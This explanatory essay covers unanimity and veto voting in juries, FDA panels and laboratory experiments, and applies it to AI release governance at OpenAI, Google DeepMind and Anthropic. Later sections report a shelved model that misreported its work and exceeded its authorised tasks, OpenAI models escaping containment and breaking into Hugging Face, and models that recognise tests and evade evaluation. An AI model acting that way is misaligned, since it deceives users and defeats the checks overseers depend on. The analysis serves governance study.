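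Urfalino and Costa examined 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old procedure and found that 17 were unanimous. They think most of these reflected real agreement rather than pressure to conform, since large majorities were common and close votes were rare.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to measure the pressure. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from transcripts of meetings held between 1996 and 2014. Members were unanimous on 48 per cent of the questions when they voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously. This difference alone doesn't prove that members copied one another, because the questions may also have changed.

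The researchers therefore fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own evidence and others also take earlier votes into account. They used the simultaneous votes, where copying is impossible, to help estimate how accurate members are and how much evidence they require before voting yes. They then used the exact sequence of the earlier, spoken votes to estimate how many members were responding to their colleagues. Members spoke in seating order, which helps because it was unrelated to their educational background or to whether they were regular members.

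By this estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn differed from how the member would have voted without seeing the others. The gap isn't surprising, because members willing to follow colleagues will often have evidence that points the same way as their colleagues' evidence. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018), estimated that 46 per cent of members considered the earlier votes and that 17 per cent of those changed their own, or about 8 per cent of all members.

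Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55 per cent compared with 38 per cent). In simulations with even starting odds, the estimated amount of copying raised the share of unanimous votes from 9 to 25 per cent. Copying by a small minority can make a committee look much more united than it is. Newham and Midjord also calculate that simultaneous voting would make assessments more accurate, especially when members' information is poor.

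Their estimates don't show why members followed one another. The model assumes that experts want their own vote to be right, which would describe both someone who is honestly learning from colleagues and someone who wants to look well informed.

Copying may not be the main reason for the unanimous votes. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, found a similar fall in unanimity, from about 45 to 26 per cent. It also found that after the reform, discussions before the vote covered a wider range of topics, and members spoke for more equal amounts of time and put more of their questions to one another. Once the researchers allowed for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting method shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that members who can't hear their colleagues'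 votes before casting their own have more reason to ask for their colleagues' views during the discussion.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also reports that drugs recommended under simultaneous voting were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need a new warning of the most serious kind. The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so greater strictness doesn't explain the improvement. However, at around the time it changed the voting procedure, the FDA also made it harder for experts with financial ties to serve on the committees, so the new procedure may not explain all of the improvement either.

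## Discussion before the vote and ballots with more than two answers

After the FDA's committees stopped voting aloud in turn, members put more of their questions to one another before the vote. Reviewers who talk first can learn directly what they would otherwise have to infer by assuming that their vote decides the outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model leaves out this discussion, and in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen cites that omission as a reason not to abolish unanimous verdicts based on his paper.

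### Straw polls

Suppose the bakery's partners share their signals before they vote on the oven. Two report good signals and one reports a bad one, so all three know that the oven is 80 per cent likely to pay. The partner with the bad signal approves, and his vote is sincere because it follows from everything he knows. If the partners always share their signals and vote this way, they decide as well as they would under majority rule, although each can still block.

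*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) showed that sincere voting can be an equilibrium under unanimity if jurors communicate first. For example, the twelve reviewers, whose signals are correct 80 per cent of the time, want to be 90 per cent sure that a proposal is safe, so they need at least seven good signals. A reviewer with a bad signal could falsely report a good one, but this would change the result only if exactly six of the others had good signals. The proposal would then pass with the evidence evenly split, which she doesn't want. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, and the group does as well as under the 7-of-12 rule.

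This works only if the reviewers' preferences are close enough. Coughlan describes his conditions as fairly general, whereas Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, write that pooling all the information requires very similar preferences. Preferences have to be closer when the signals are less accurate. In the example, six good signals out of twelve make the proposal 50 per cent likely to be safe, and seven make it 94 per cent likely, so reviewers with thresholds of 60 and 90 per cent agree about every possible set of signals. If the signals were correct only 60 per cent of the time, seven good ones would make the proposal 69 per cent likely to be safe, eight 84 per cent and nine 92 per cent. The same two reviewers would disagree if there were seven or eight good signals.

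After an honest poll, the final votes reveal little about individual reviewers, because either all twelve approve or all twelve block. They may all approve even when five of them received bad signals, so an observer who wants to know what each reviewer thought needs the record of the poll. The result is much better evidence about the proposal than when reviewers vote strategically without talking. If the proposal passes, the odds that it is safe are about 250 to one, compared with fifty to one without discussion.

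Reviewers may fail to use a poll even when they have identical preferences. If everyone expects the responses to be meaningless, nobody has a reason to respond carefully, so the responses do end up meaningless.

### Retrials

Coughlan's other result concerns mistrials. Povilonis (2026) explains that in forty-nine American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. If the jurors disagree, the jury is hung, and the prosecution may try the case again.

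Suppose the decision about the oven works this way. Three people vote by their signals. If they are unanimous, the decision is final, and otherwise three new people with new evidence vote. A good oven gets three approvals with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and three blocks with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The group therefore ends up buying it with probability

0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.985.

By the same calculation, it rejects a bad oven 98.5 per cent of the time.

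A voter with a bad signal no longer has a reason to approve. If the other two approve, two signals are good and one is bad, so the oven is 80 per cent likely to pay. Blocking would mean losing the oven in an ordinary unanimous vote, but here it leads to a new vote that will be right 98.5 per cent of the time, which is better than buying now. If the other two block, blocking too gives a decision that is right 98.5 per cent of the time, and a new vote could do no better. So the voter blocks in either case, as long as each new vote costs less than about a tenth of what a mistake would cost.

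Some of this accuracy comes from extra evidence, since the average decision takes 1.9 votes and so uses almost six signals. But a single majority vote by seven people would still be wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. The delay becomes a problem in larger groups, since twelve people who follow their signals would need nearly fifteen votes on average to reach unanimity.

Coughlan's argument would apply to an approval gate if only a unanimous panel could reject a proposal and a divided vote sent it to a new panel instead of defeating it. Sending a proposal to a new panel after every block, including unanimous ones, would be dangerous, because an unsafe proposal has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing each vote in the three-person example and would eventually get through.

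### A reason to hide evidence

Two reviewers may have reason to mislead each other even if both want safe proposals to pass and unsafe ones to fail. Suppose Hal wants to approve a proposal if it is more than 40 per cent likely to be safe, while Gina wants to be 90 per cent sure it is safe. Both start out thinking the proposal is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each has a signal that is correct 80 per cent of the time.

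| Signals | Chance that the proposal is safe | Hal wants to | Gina wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 94% | approve | approve |
| One good, one bad | 50% | approve | block |
| Both bad | 6% | block | block |

If Hal has a bad signal and admits it, Gina will block. If he claims to have a good one, she will approve whenever her own signal is good, and he gets the result he wants. He risks nothing by lying, because he can still block the proposal himself if she turns out to have a bad signal.

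Gina can work this out, so she ignores what he says. Her own good signal makes her only 80 per cent confident, so she blocks. Both signals are good 34 per cent of the time, and the proposal fails in those cases although both reviewers would want it to pass if they knew about both signals. Honest discussion would be possible if Hal's threshold were 60 per cent, because he and Gina would then both want two good signals before letting the proposal pass.

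It would also help if Hal could show Gina his evidence, such as a test report, instead of describing it. He would show a good report, so Gina would take a refusal as a sign that the report was bad.

### When reviewers don't know each other's biases

The veto made Hal's lie safe. Bouton and colleagues credit David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen (2006) with showing that when preferences are uncertain, it is especially hard to get people with veto power to reveal what they know.

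For example, suppose Ines is one of three reviewers, with the same starting odds and kind of signal as before. She wants to approve if a proposal is more likely than not to be safe, which takes two good signals. The other two report honestly and believe what she says, but she doesn't know whether both are strict and want three good signals or both are lenient and want only one.

If Ines has a bad signal under majority rule, she takes a risk by calling it good:

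- If the others are strict and both have good signals, her lie gets a proposal passed that is 80 per cent likely to be safe. She gains from this.
- If the others are lenient and both have bad signals, her lie makes them pass a proposal that is almost certainly unsafe. She can't stop them, because they outvote her.

The second situation is worse for her, and the signals that lead to it are more common, so she tells the truth unless she is more than 84 per cent sure that the others are strict. For similar reasons, she reveals a good signal unless she is more than 84 per cent sure that they are lenient.

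Under unanimity, Ines can block the unsafe proposal herself, so she risks nothing by exaggerating. She will call a bad signal good if there is any chance that the others are strict. The others have the same reason to distrust her as Gina had to distrust Hal.

A result by the economists Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv (2007) might seem to contradict this. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as showing that different voting rules have the same equilibrium outcomes once people can deliberate. The basic reason is that a group can reach a decision in discussion and then vote unanimously for it. If twelve people do this and the rule requires between two and eleven approvals, no single person can change the result by voting differently. An agreement that is stable under one of these rules is therefore stable under all of them.

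This argument doesn't extend to an approval gate, where one reviewer who dislikes the group's conclusion can block it. It also shows only that the same outcomes are possible under the other rules, not that groups will reach the same outcome. People may vote for a conclusion that most of them dislike, because no single vote would change the result.

### Experiments on discussion

People in laboratory experiments tend to be more honest than these models predict. Guarnaschelli and colleagues let some groups hold a straw poll before voting, and Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) let participants exchange chat messages. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) report in *A rationale for unanimity in committees* that both kinds of communication largely removed the difference between majority rule and unanimity. Goeree and Yariv also gave some participants conflicting interests, which in theory should have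 prevented honest discussion. Participants mostly told the truth anyway, and their groups pooled their information well.

Breitmoser and Valasek studied a different motive for lying. Their participants all wanted the group to decide correctly, but each also received a bonus for voting a particular way. The bonus could represent avoiding blame or the satisfaction of voting on principle.

The experiment took place in Berlin in 2016 with 186 participants, who played 50 rounds in randomly formed groups of three. In each round, the group decided whether the state was red or blue. Each participant saw a private signal that was correct 60 per cent of the time, sent the others a message saying "red" or "blue", and then voted. With the low bonus, everyone got 40 points if the group was right, and each person who voted red got 10 points whether or not red was correct. With the high bonus, these amounts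 were 35 and 15. Given these payoffs, the group's best decision was blue if all three signals were blue, and red otherwise.

Under majority rule, a participant could benefit by saying "blue" to persuade the other two to vote blue, while voting red to collect the bonus. Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if all three voted for it, so nobody could get the bonus at the others' expense. The groups had up to three attempts to agree. If they failed, the decision was red and everyone received the bonus.

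Breitmoser and Valasek's formulas imply that, for groups of three with signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, unanimity has an advantage over majority rule when the bonus is worth between 10 and 54 per cent of a correct decision. In that range, sending honest messages and then making the best decision for the group is an equilibrium under unanimity but not under majority rule. The bonuses in the experiment were worth 25 and 43 per cent, both within the range.

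| | Majority, low bonus | Unanimity, low bonus | Majority, high bonus | Unanimity, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages after a red signal | 90% | 96% | 79% | 94% |
| Honest messages after a blue signal | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Groups that chose blue when blue was best | 61% | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| Groups that chose red when red was best | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |

As the theory predicted, participants with red signals were more likely to claim a blue one under majority rule, and a higher bonus made them do it more often. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that 20 to 26 per cent of participants followed the strategy of saying "blue" and voting red under majority rule, and almost none did under unanimity. When all three messages were blue and the bonus was high, participants who had lied voted blue 16 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who had told the truth.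 Participants also gave other people's messages less weight under majority rule.

The result supports unanimity only when everyone wants the group to reach the same decision. Hal and Gina disagreed about the decision, and unanimity made it safe for Hal to lie. The experimental rule also differs from that of an ordinary gate. A group could vote again after a split, and when it failed to agree, even those who had voted blue got the bonus. At a gate with a public record, a reviewer's approval stays on the record even if somebody else blocks the proposal.

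In *Why Do Committees Work?*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2023) return to the same experiment and ask why the groups did better than theory predicts. This time they measure how often a group chose the colour that most of its signals favoured. The prediction in the table is for the best equilibrium among people who reason correctly about probabilities.

| Rule and bonus | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
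| Majority, low | 62% | 68% |
| Majority, high | 50% | 67% |
| Unanimity, low | 64% | 78% |
| Unanimity, high | 64% | 73% |

When the researchers divided each of the sixteen sessions in half, the groups did worse than predicted in only one of the 32 halves.

A dislike of lying can't explain this on its own, because participants would then have told the truth in their messages but voted red for the bonus more often than they did. They weren't naive about one another either, since they correctly anticipated how honest the messages would be. Breitmoser and Valasek conclude that participants overreacted to evidence, treating signals and messages as more reliable than they were. For instance, in the second half of the unanimity sessions, when a participant had a red signal but received two blue messages, red was correct 37 per cent of the time, but participants voted as if the chance were 32 per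 cent. People who overestimate the reliability of evidence also overestimate the harm done by a false message or a selfish vote. The standard equilibrium model with random errors explains about 40 per cent of the behaviour, and adding overreaction raises this to 87 per cent.

"Better" here means closer to the evidence, not more profitable. Groups that always made the most profitable decision would have followed the majority of their signals 64 per cent of the time. They could exceed that figure only by choosing blue when they had two blue signals, which cost them more in lost bonuses than it gained them in accuracy. An outsider who wants a committee to follow its evidence might welcome this mistake. It may be uncommon among experienced reviewers who know how reliable their tests are, though participants showed little sign of unlearning it over 50 rounds.

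### Separating a doubt from a veto

Discussion isn't always possible, because reviewers may be short of time, hold confidential information or distrust one another. Bouton and colleagues propose changing the ballot instead. Under their majority rule with veto power, each person can approve, reject or veto. A proposal passes if a majority approve and nobody vetoes it.

With this ballot, a bakery partner with a bad signal can approve, reject or veto the purchase. The choice between rejecting and approving matters only if exactly one of the other two approves. The partners then have one good signal and two bad ones between them, so he should reject. The choice between rejecting and vetoing matters only if both of the others approve. The oven is then 80 per cent likely to pay, so he shouldn't veto. He therefore rejects, and the others can outvote him if their evidence is good. On an ordinary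 ballot, he has to either stop the purchase by himself or hide his doubt by approving.

The partners now buy the oven exactly when at least two signals are good. They make the wrong choice 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 22 per cent when they vote strategically on the ordinary ballot. A partner who would lose out personally, perhaps because the oven would take up her workspace, can still veto it. The others can vote as if nobody will veto, because their votes make no difference if somebody does.

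In Bouton and colleagues' example, signals are correct two-thirds of the time. They report that a group of three makes the right decision, meaning the one its pooled signals support, about 88 per cent of the time under unanimity and always with the new ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula gives 73 per cent for unanimity. The 88 per cent figure may be a ratio of two success rates, since unanimity leads to the better option 65 per cent of the time and the new ballot 74 per cent, and 65 is about 88 per cent of 74.

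The advantage doesn't depend on these numbers. Bouton and colleagues prove that if all the members who care about the evidence have the same threshold, nobody would prefer unanimity to the new ballot, even after learning their own signal and interests. They also show that the group will always follow its pooled evidence if the required number of approvals is set correctly. For the twelve reviewers with a 90 per cent threshold, the correct number is seven.

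When one bad signal is strong enough to outweigh good signals from everyone else, people who receive it use their vetoes, and the new ballot gives the same results as unanimity. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can still stop a proposal that eleven colleagues support.

An observer can learn more from three answers than from two. If everyone has the same threshold and the signals are equally reliable in both directions, an approval reveals a good signal, a rejection reveals a bad one, and a veto shows that the member objects for reasons of their own. The answers are harder to interpret if some members are more cautious than others. In one of Bouton and colleagues' examples, ordinary members reject on a bad signal, while cautious members reject on a good signal and veto on a bad one, so a rejection can mean either signal depending on who casts it. The three-answer ballot nevertheless did better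 than unanimity in every case they computed for three members with two levels of caution.

The new ballot has a second equilibrium, in which nobody uses the middle answer. People with bad signals then either approve or veto, as they would under unanimity, and the results are no better. Bouton and colleagues consider this equilibrium less plausible. They compared the two ballots in controlled experiments, published as *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), and report strong support overall for the new one.

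The United Nations Security Council has used a similar rule for decades. A resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter's wording suggests that a permanent member's abstention should count as a veto, but the council has consistently treated it as weaker than a veto. In 1947, Britain abstained on a resolution and explained that it did not want its abstention to invalidate a decision that had the necessary majority. Of the 1,068 resolutions adopted between 1946 and 1997, 300 passed without the explicit support of all five permanent members. Bouton and colleagues cite observers who believe that the council would have adopted very few substantive decisions in its early years if abstentions had counted as vetoes.

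### Voting in two rounds

A group can also keep the two-answer ballot and vote twice. In the procedure that Han and colleagues study, everyone first votes in a non-binding poll. After seeing how many votes each side received, they vote again, and the majority in the second round decides.

In Han and colleagues' model, some voters always want the proposal to pass, some always want it to fail, and the rest want it to pass only if it is good. Neither of the first two groups is a majority. Han and colleagues prove that, as the number of voters grows, an equilibrium leads to the decision a majority would want if they knew the truth, provided that no group of voters could gain much by deviating from it. In one such equilibrium, voters in the third group follow their signals in the poll and then vote sincerely.

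Their example has 20 voters deciding on a restrictive policy during an epidemic. Five always support it, six always oppose it and nine want it only if the disease is spreading widely. They think this is 60 per cent likely. Each voter gets an alarming signal with probability 0.8 if the disease is spreading widely and 0.6 if it isn't. The nine open-minded voters support the policy in the second round if it gets at least eleven votes in the poll. Five of those votes come from the people who always support it, so at least six of the nine must have had alarming signals.

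The fixed supporters and opponents don't reveal their signals in the poll, because each side wants to persuade the open-minded voters. The open-minded voters can allow for this if they know how many people are on each side.

The general result doesn't extend to a second round in which anyone can veto. In the epidemic example, any of the six opponents would block the policy, however dangerous the disease. If each reviewer at an approval gate independently had a 5 per cent chance of being a fixed opponent, a group of twelve would have only a 54 per cent chance of containing no fixed opponents, and a group of forty only a 13 per cent chance.

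A poll can still help at a gate if no reviewer is determined to oppose the proposal whatever the evidence, and the reviewers agree on how much evidence they need. Everyone then draws the same conclusion from the poll and votes the same way, so the outcome is the same whether the second round requires a majority or unanimity. Coughlan's straw poll works under these conditions.

Han and colleagues also tested majority voting in one and two rounds with language models as voters. Forty simulated voters voted on whether to hire a candidate, and 32 of them wanted to hire the candidate only if qualified. When even unqualified candidates often made a good impression, groups using the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made the right choice in 56 per cent of one-round votes and 88 per cent of two-round votes. Groups using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, were right about half the time with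 either procedure. Each figure comes from 50 votes with a single model, so the experiment shows only that a poll can help voters who know how to interpret it.

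## Decisions to release advanced AI systems

A company deciding whether to release an AI model faces the same kind of choice as reviewers in a sequential veto procedure, but the theory of these procedures applies directly only if each reviewer can stop the release alone. AI developers consult many people who have no such veto. Economists developed the theory with juries, hiring committees and drug panels in mind, so applying it to AI releases is an inference from general results.

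### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, covers models that could cause severe harm. It gives roles to three bodies, which normally act in this order:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
2. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model.
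3. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's advisory group has no veto. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, and the rules for the group don't mention a vote. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, so a member with doubts doesn't have to oppose the release outright.

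OpenAI's board has a veto. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body, and Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported that it can delay a launch over safety concerns.

A release therefore needs the chief executive's approval, while the board can let it through by doing nothing. To an outsider, the board's silence is weaker evidence of safety than an approval. Suppose the board examines 30 per cent of releases, and reverses half of the unsafe ones it examines and 5 per cent of the safe ones. If outsiders knew that the board had examined a model and let the release stand, the odds that the model is safe would rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. If they know only that the board did nothing, the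 odds rise by a factor of 0.985 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.16, because the board does not examine most releases.

A board that never reverses a decision may still have influence, because a chief executive who expects the board to stop a release has little reason to approve it. The board's power to veto then prevents the release, but no veto is recorded.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to some limits. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its reasoning, which it may shorten or redact. These rules don't entitle outsiders to any individual member's opinion. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted when the framework came out that it doesn't identify the members.

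Later documents add detail without changing these roles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It refers to the older framework for how OpenAI makes release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The resulting judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which doesn't commit OpenAI to consulting it every time. The rules may change soon, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

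### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to an approval gate. When a model reaches one of the capability levels that the company tracks, Google DeepMind can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The same condition applies to high-risk internal uses if the model might escape human control or greatly speed up AI research.

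The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for referring problems upwards. It doesn't specify who makes the final decision, whether one objection can stop a release, in what order the reviewers act or whether the company records their individual judgements. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls this section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

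When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026, it gave more power over the review of its models to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that chooses some of the company's directors. The trust can now request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The trust can therefore veto a reviewer, but none of these new powers lets it veto a release. Anthropic didn't state in its note on the revision who decides on releases.

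In an earlier version of the policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer determined whether a model was far enough below the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Either of them may have been able to refuse approval, or one may have been able to overrule the other, who would then have been only an adviser. An outsider would have to know which arrangement applied before drawing any conclusion from their agreement.

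### What the White House accord gives outsiders

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

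None of these commitments gives an outsider a veto. In the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The committee could delay a release by insisting on a repair first, but that power would belong to the committee rather than the auditor.

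The auditor also answers a narrower question than a reviewer does. An auditor could find that every control works as designed and still think the company shouldn't release the model, but the accord provides no vote for expressing that opinion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing, so favourable audits from two companies may mean different things.

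### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

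NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model had improved in some ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but didn't meet the standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done.

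These accounts don't state who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, it belonged to the chief executive or a designated person unless the board intervened. Several quite different histories would fit what OpenAI disclosed:

- The advisory group unanimously opposed the release, and the chief executive agreed.
- The group was divided, and its chair recommended further tests.
- The group recommended release with stronger safeguards, but the chief executive preferred to wait.
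- The chief executive withdrew the model before the group had made a recommendation.

In the first case, every member of the advisory group thought the model was unready. In the third, perhaps no member thought so, provided that OpenAI added safeguards. An outsider who took the shelving as the group's verdict would be right in the first case but wrong in the third.

It is also unclear how dangerous the decision-makers thought GPT-6.1 Astra was. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, but a model can miss a high bar by a little or a lot. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity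 capability. The two decisions don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was more dangerous, because OpenAI's stated objection to it concerned its conduct rather than its cyber skills.

There were incentives both to release the model and to withhold it. Shelving it a day before the annual developer conference was presumably embarrassing, which makes it more likely that the concern was serious. But in July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another failure would have brought heavy blame. Reviewers who expect such blame may hold back a model they would otherwise consider safe enough. An outsider who doesn't know how strong each incentive was can't tell which way to correct for them.

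News reports described the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra as cancelled. In November, however, OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. By that account, the September decision blocked the model at one review in a series that might still end in approval.

### Advice, standards and blame

Everyone involved in deciding whether to release an advanced AI system presumably wants to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much risk justifies a delay. A chief executive has to consider revenue and competitors, while a safety adviser may give these little weight. They would then be like Hal and Gina, who had the same aim but different thresholds.

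Hal could safely exaggerate because he still had a veto. An adviser without a veto may have the opposite temptation. Suppose the chief executive will release a model if it is at least 60 per cent likely to be safe, but the adviser wants at least 90 per cent. If the adviser's evidence suggests that a model is 80 per cent likely to be safe, an honest report leads to a release that the adviser opposes, so the adviser may overstate the danger. A chief executive who suspects this will discount the warning. The adviser has less room to exaggerate when both of them can read written test results.

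Advice can also restrain a decision-maker who learns nothing from it. Suppose the advisory group has recorded its opposition, and the chief executive would be blamed for releasing an unsafe model against that advice. With the payoffs from the earlier example of blame, the highest risk the chief executive will accept falls from about 17 per cent to about 9 per cent. The recommendation would therefore block the release of a model with a 12 per cent chance of being unsafe, even though the group has no formal veto. This effect depends on the advice becoming known after a failure.

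OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term might hesitate to oppose a launch that leadership favours. If so, a favourable recommendation may show only that no member thought opposing the launch was worth a conflict. Confidential channels give limited protection. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, but a reviewer who loses an argument about an acceptable level of risk hasn't necessarily seen a breach.

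Standards for release can change even if the reviewers and the evidence stay the same. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider what other public models can do, because releasing one more model adds little risk if equally capable ones with weak safeguards are already available. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards after another developer's release, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. A reviewer could therefore block a model in March and approve it in June without learning anything new about it. An outsider who ignored the competitor's release would wrongly conclude that tests had shown the model to be safer.

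### When a model can come back

If a developer can revise a blocked model and submit it again, a reviewer may block it to get a better version, as with any proposal that can be resubmitted. Repeated reviews also affect what can be inferred from an eventual approval.

Suppose a safe model passes an evaluation 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes by luck 10 per cent of the time. If the odds that a model is safe were even beforehand, a pass on its only attempt raises them to nine to one. Now suppose the developer may try up to five times, the attempts are independent, and the changes between attempts don't affect safety. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least once, and an unsafe one will do so with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. If an outsider learns only that the model eventually passed, the odds that it is safe are about 2.4 to one.

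A model that fails a test because it exceeds its authorisation, then passes after retraining, may really have become safer. But training a model against a particular test may improve its score without removing the underlying problem, so an outsider needs to know what the developer changed and whether the new tests differed from the ones the model had failed.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that consults several auditors and publishes only the favourable report. This is a good reason for someone outside management to approve the choice of reviewers, as Anthropic's trust can.

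### Five reviewers and one report

At OpenAI, the advisory group works from reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can choose to ask outside experts for their opinion of that evidence. Its members may therefore have different skills but still base their judgements on much the same data.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an evaluation report on it is correct 80 per cent of the time. Five reviewers have no evidence except this report. Each approves the release if the report is favourable and blocks it if not.

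All five reviewers approve with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe, because those are the chances of a favourable report. Their unanimous approval therefore makes the odds four to one that the model is safe. The first approval alone gives an outsider the same odds, because it shows that the report was favourable, and the other four approvals are then certain whether or not the model is safe.

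If five reviewers had five independent reports, the odds that the model is safe would be 4⁵, or 1,024, to one. An outsider who mistook the evidence of a single report for that of five independent ones would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1 per cent, when it is actually 20 per cent.

Additional reviewers still help if people sometimes misread the report. The table shows the odds that the system is safe after unanimous approval, including a case where each reviewer independently draws the wrong conclusion from the shared report one time in ten.

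| Reviewers, all approving | One shared report | One shared report, sometimes misread | Separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

Having two or three people read the report almost eliminates the danger of a misreading, but the report itself could still be wrong, however many people read it.

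Reviewers add more information if each looks for something the report doesn't cover. Suppose each of the five also has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a fatal flaw in an unsafe model, and anyone who finds one blocks the release. An unsafe model then gets all five approvals with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.066, so after unanimous approval the odds that the model is safe are about twelve to one. The report contributes a factor of four and the five searches together contribute a factor of about three.

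When reviewers have separate evidence, a block suggests that one of them has found something worrying. But if they all rely on the same report and understand it correctly, they can disagree only because they apply different standards. Suppose the report implies an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe. Four reviewers who require 70 per cent will approve, and a fifth who requires 90 per cent will block. Her block shows that she is stricter than her colleagues but adds no evidence about the model.

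An outsider can't tell from the votes alone whether reviewers relied on the same evidence. Five people who read one report produce the same record as one person who read it and four who copied her. It would help to know which tests each reviewer had seen and whether any had evidence the others lacked. The number of separate teams that examine a model matters for the same reason, and at OpenAI that number is in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the company's Preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

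Separate tests may all be wrong for the same reason if a model can recognise that it is being tested. The lowest of OpenAI's three risk tiers for loss of control includes models that can tell they are in a test when prompted to consider it. The second tier covers models that can reliably evade detection under various evaluation methods.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe models pass every test, and unsafe ones pass each test by luck 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other tests. Five passes then make the odds of safety 5⁵ = 3,125 to one. But if one unsafe model in ten can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, five passes make the odds slightly less than ten to one, and more tests of the same kind can never raise them above ten to one. Only a test that such a model can't recognise, or evidence from outside the tests, could raise them further.

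### What an approval or a block would tell an outsider

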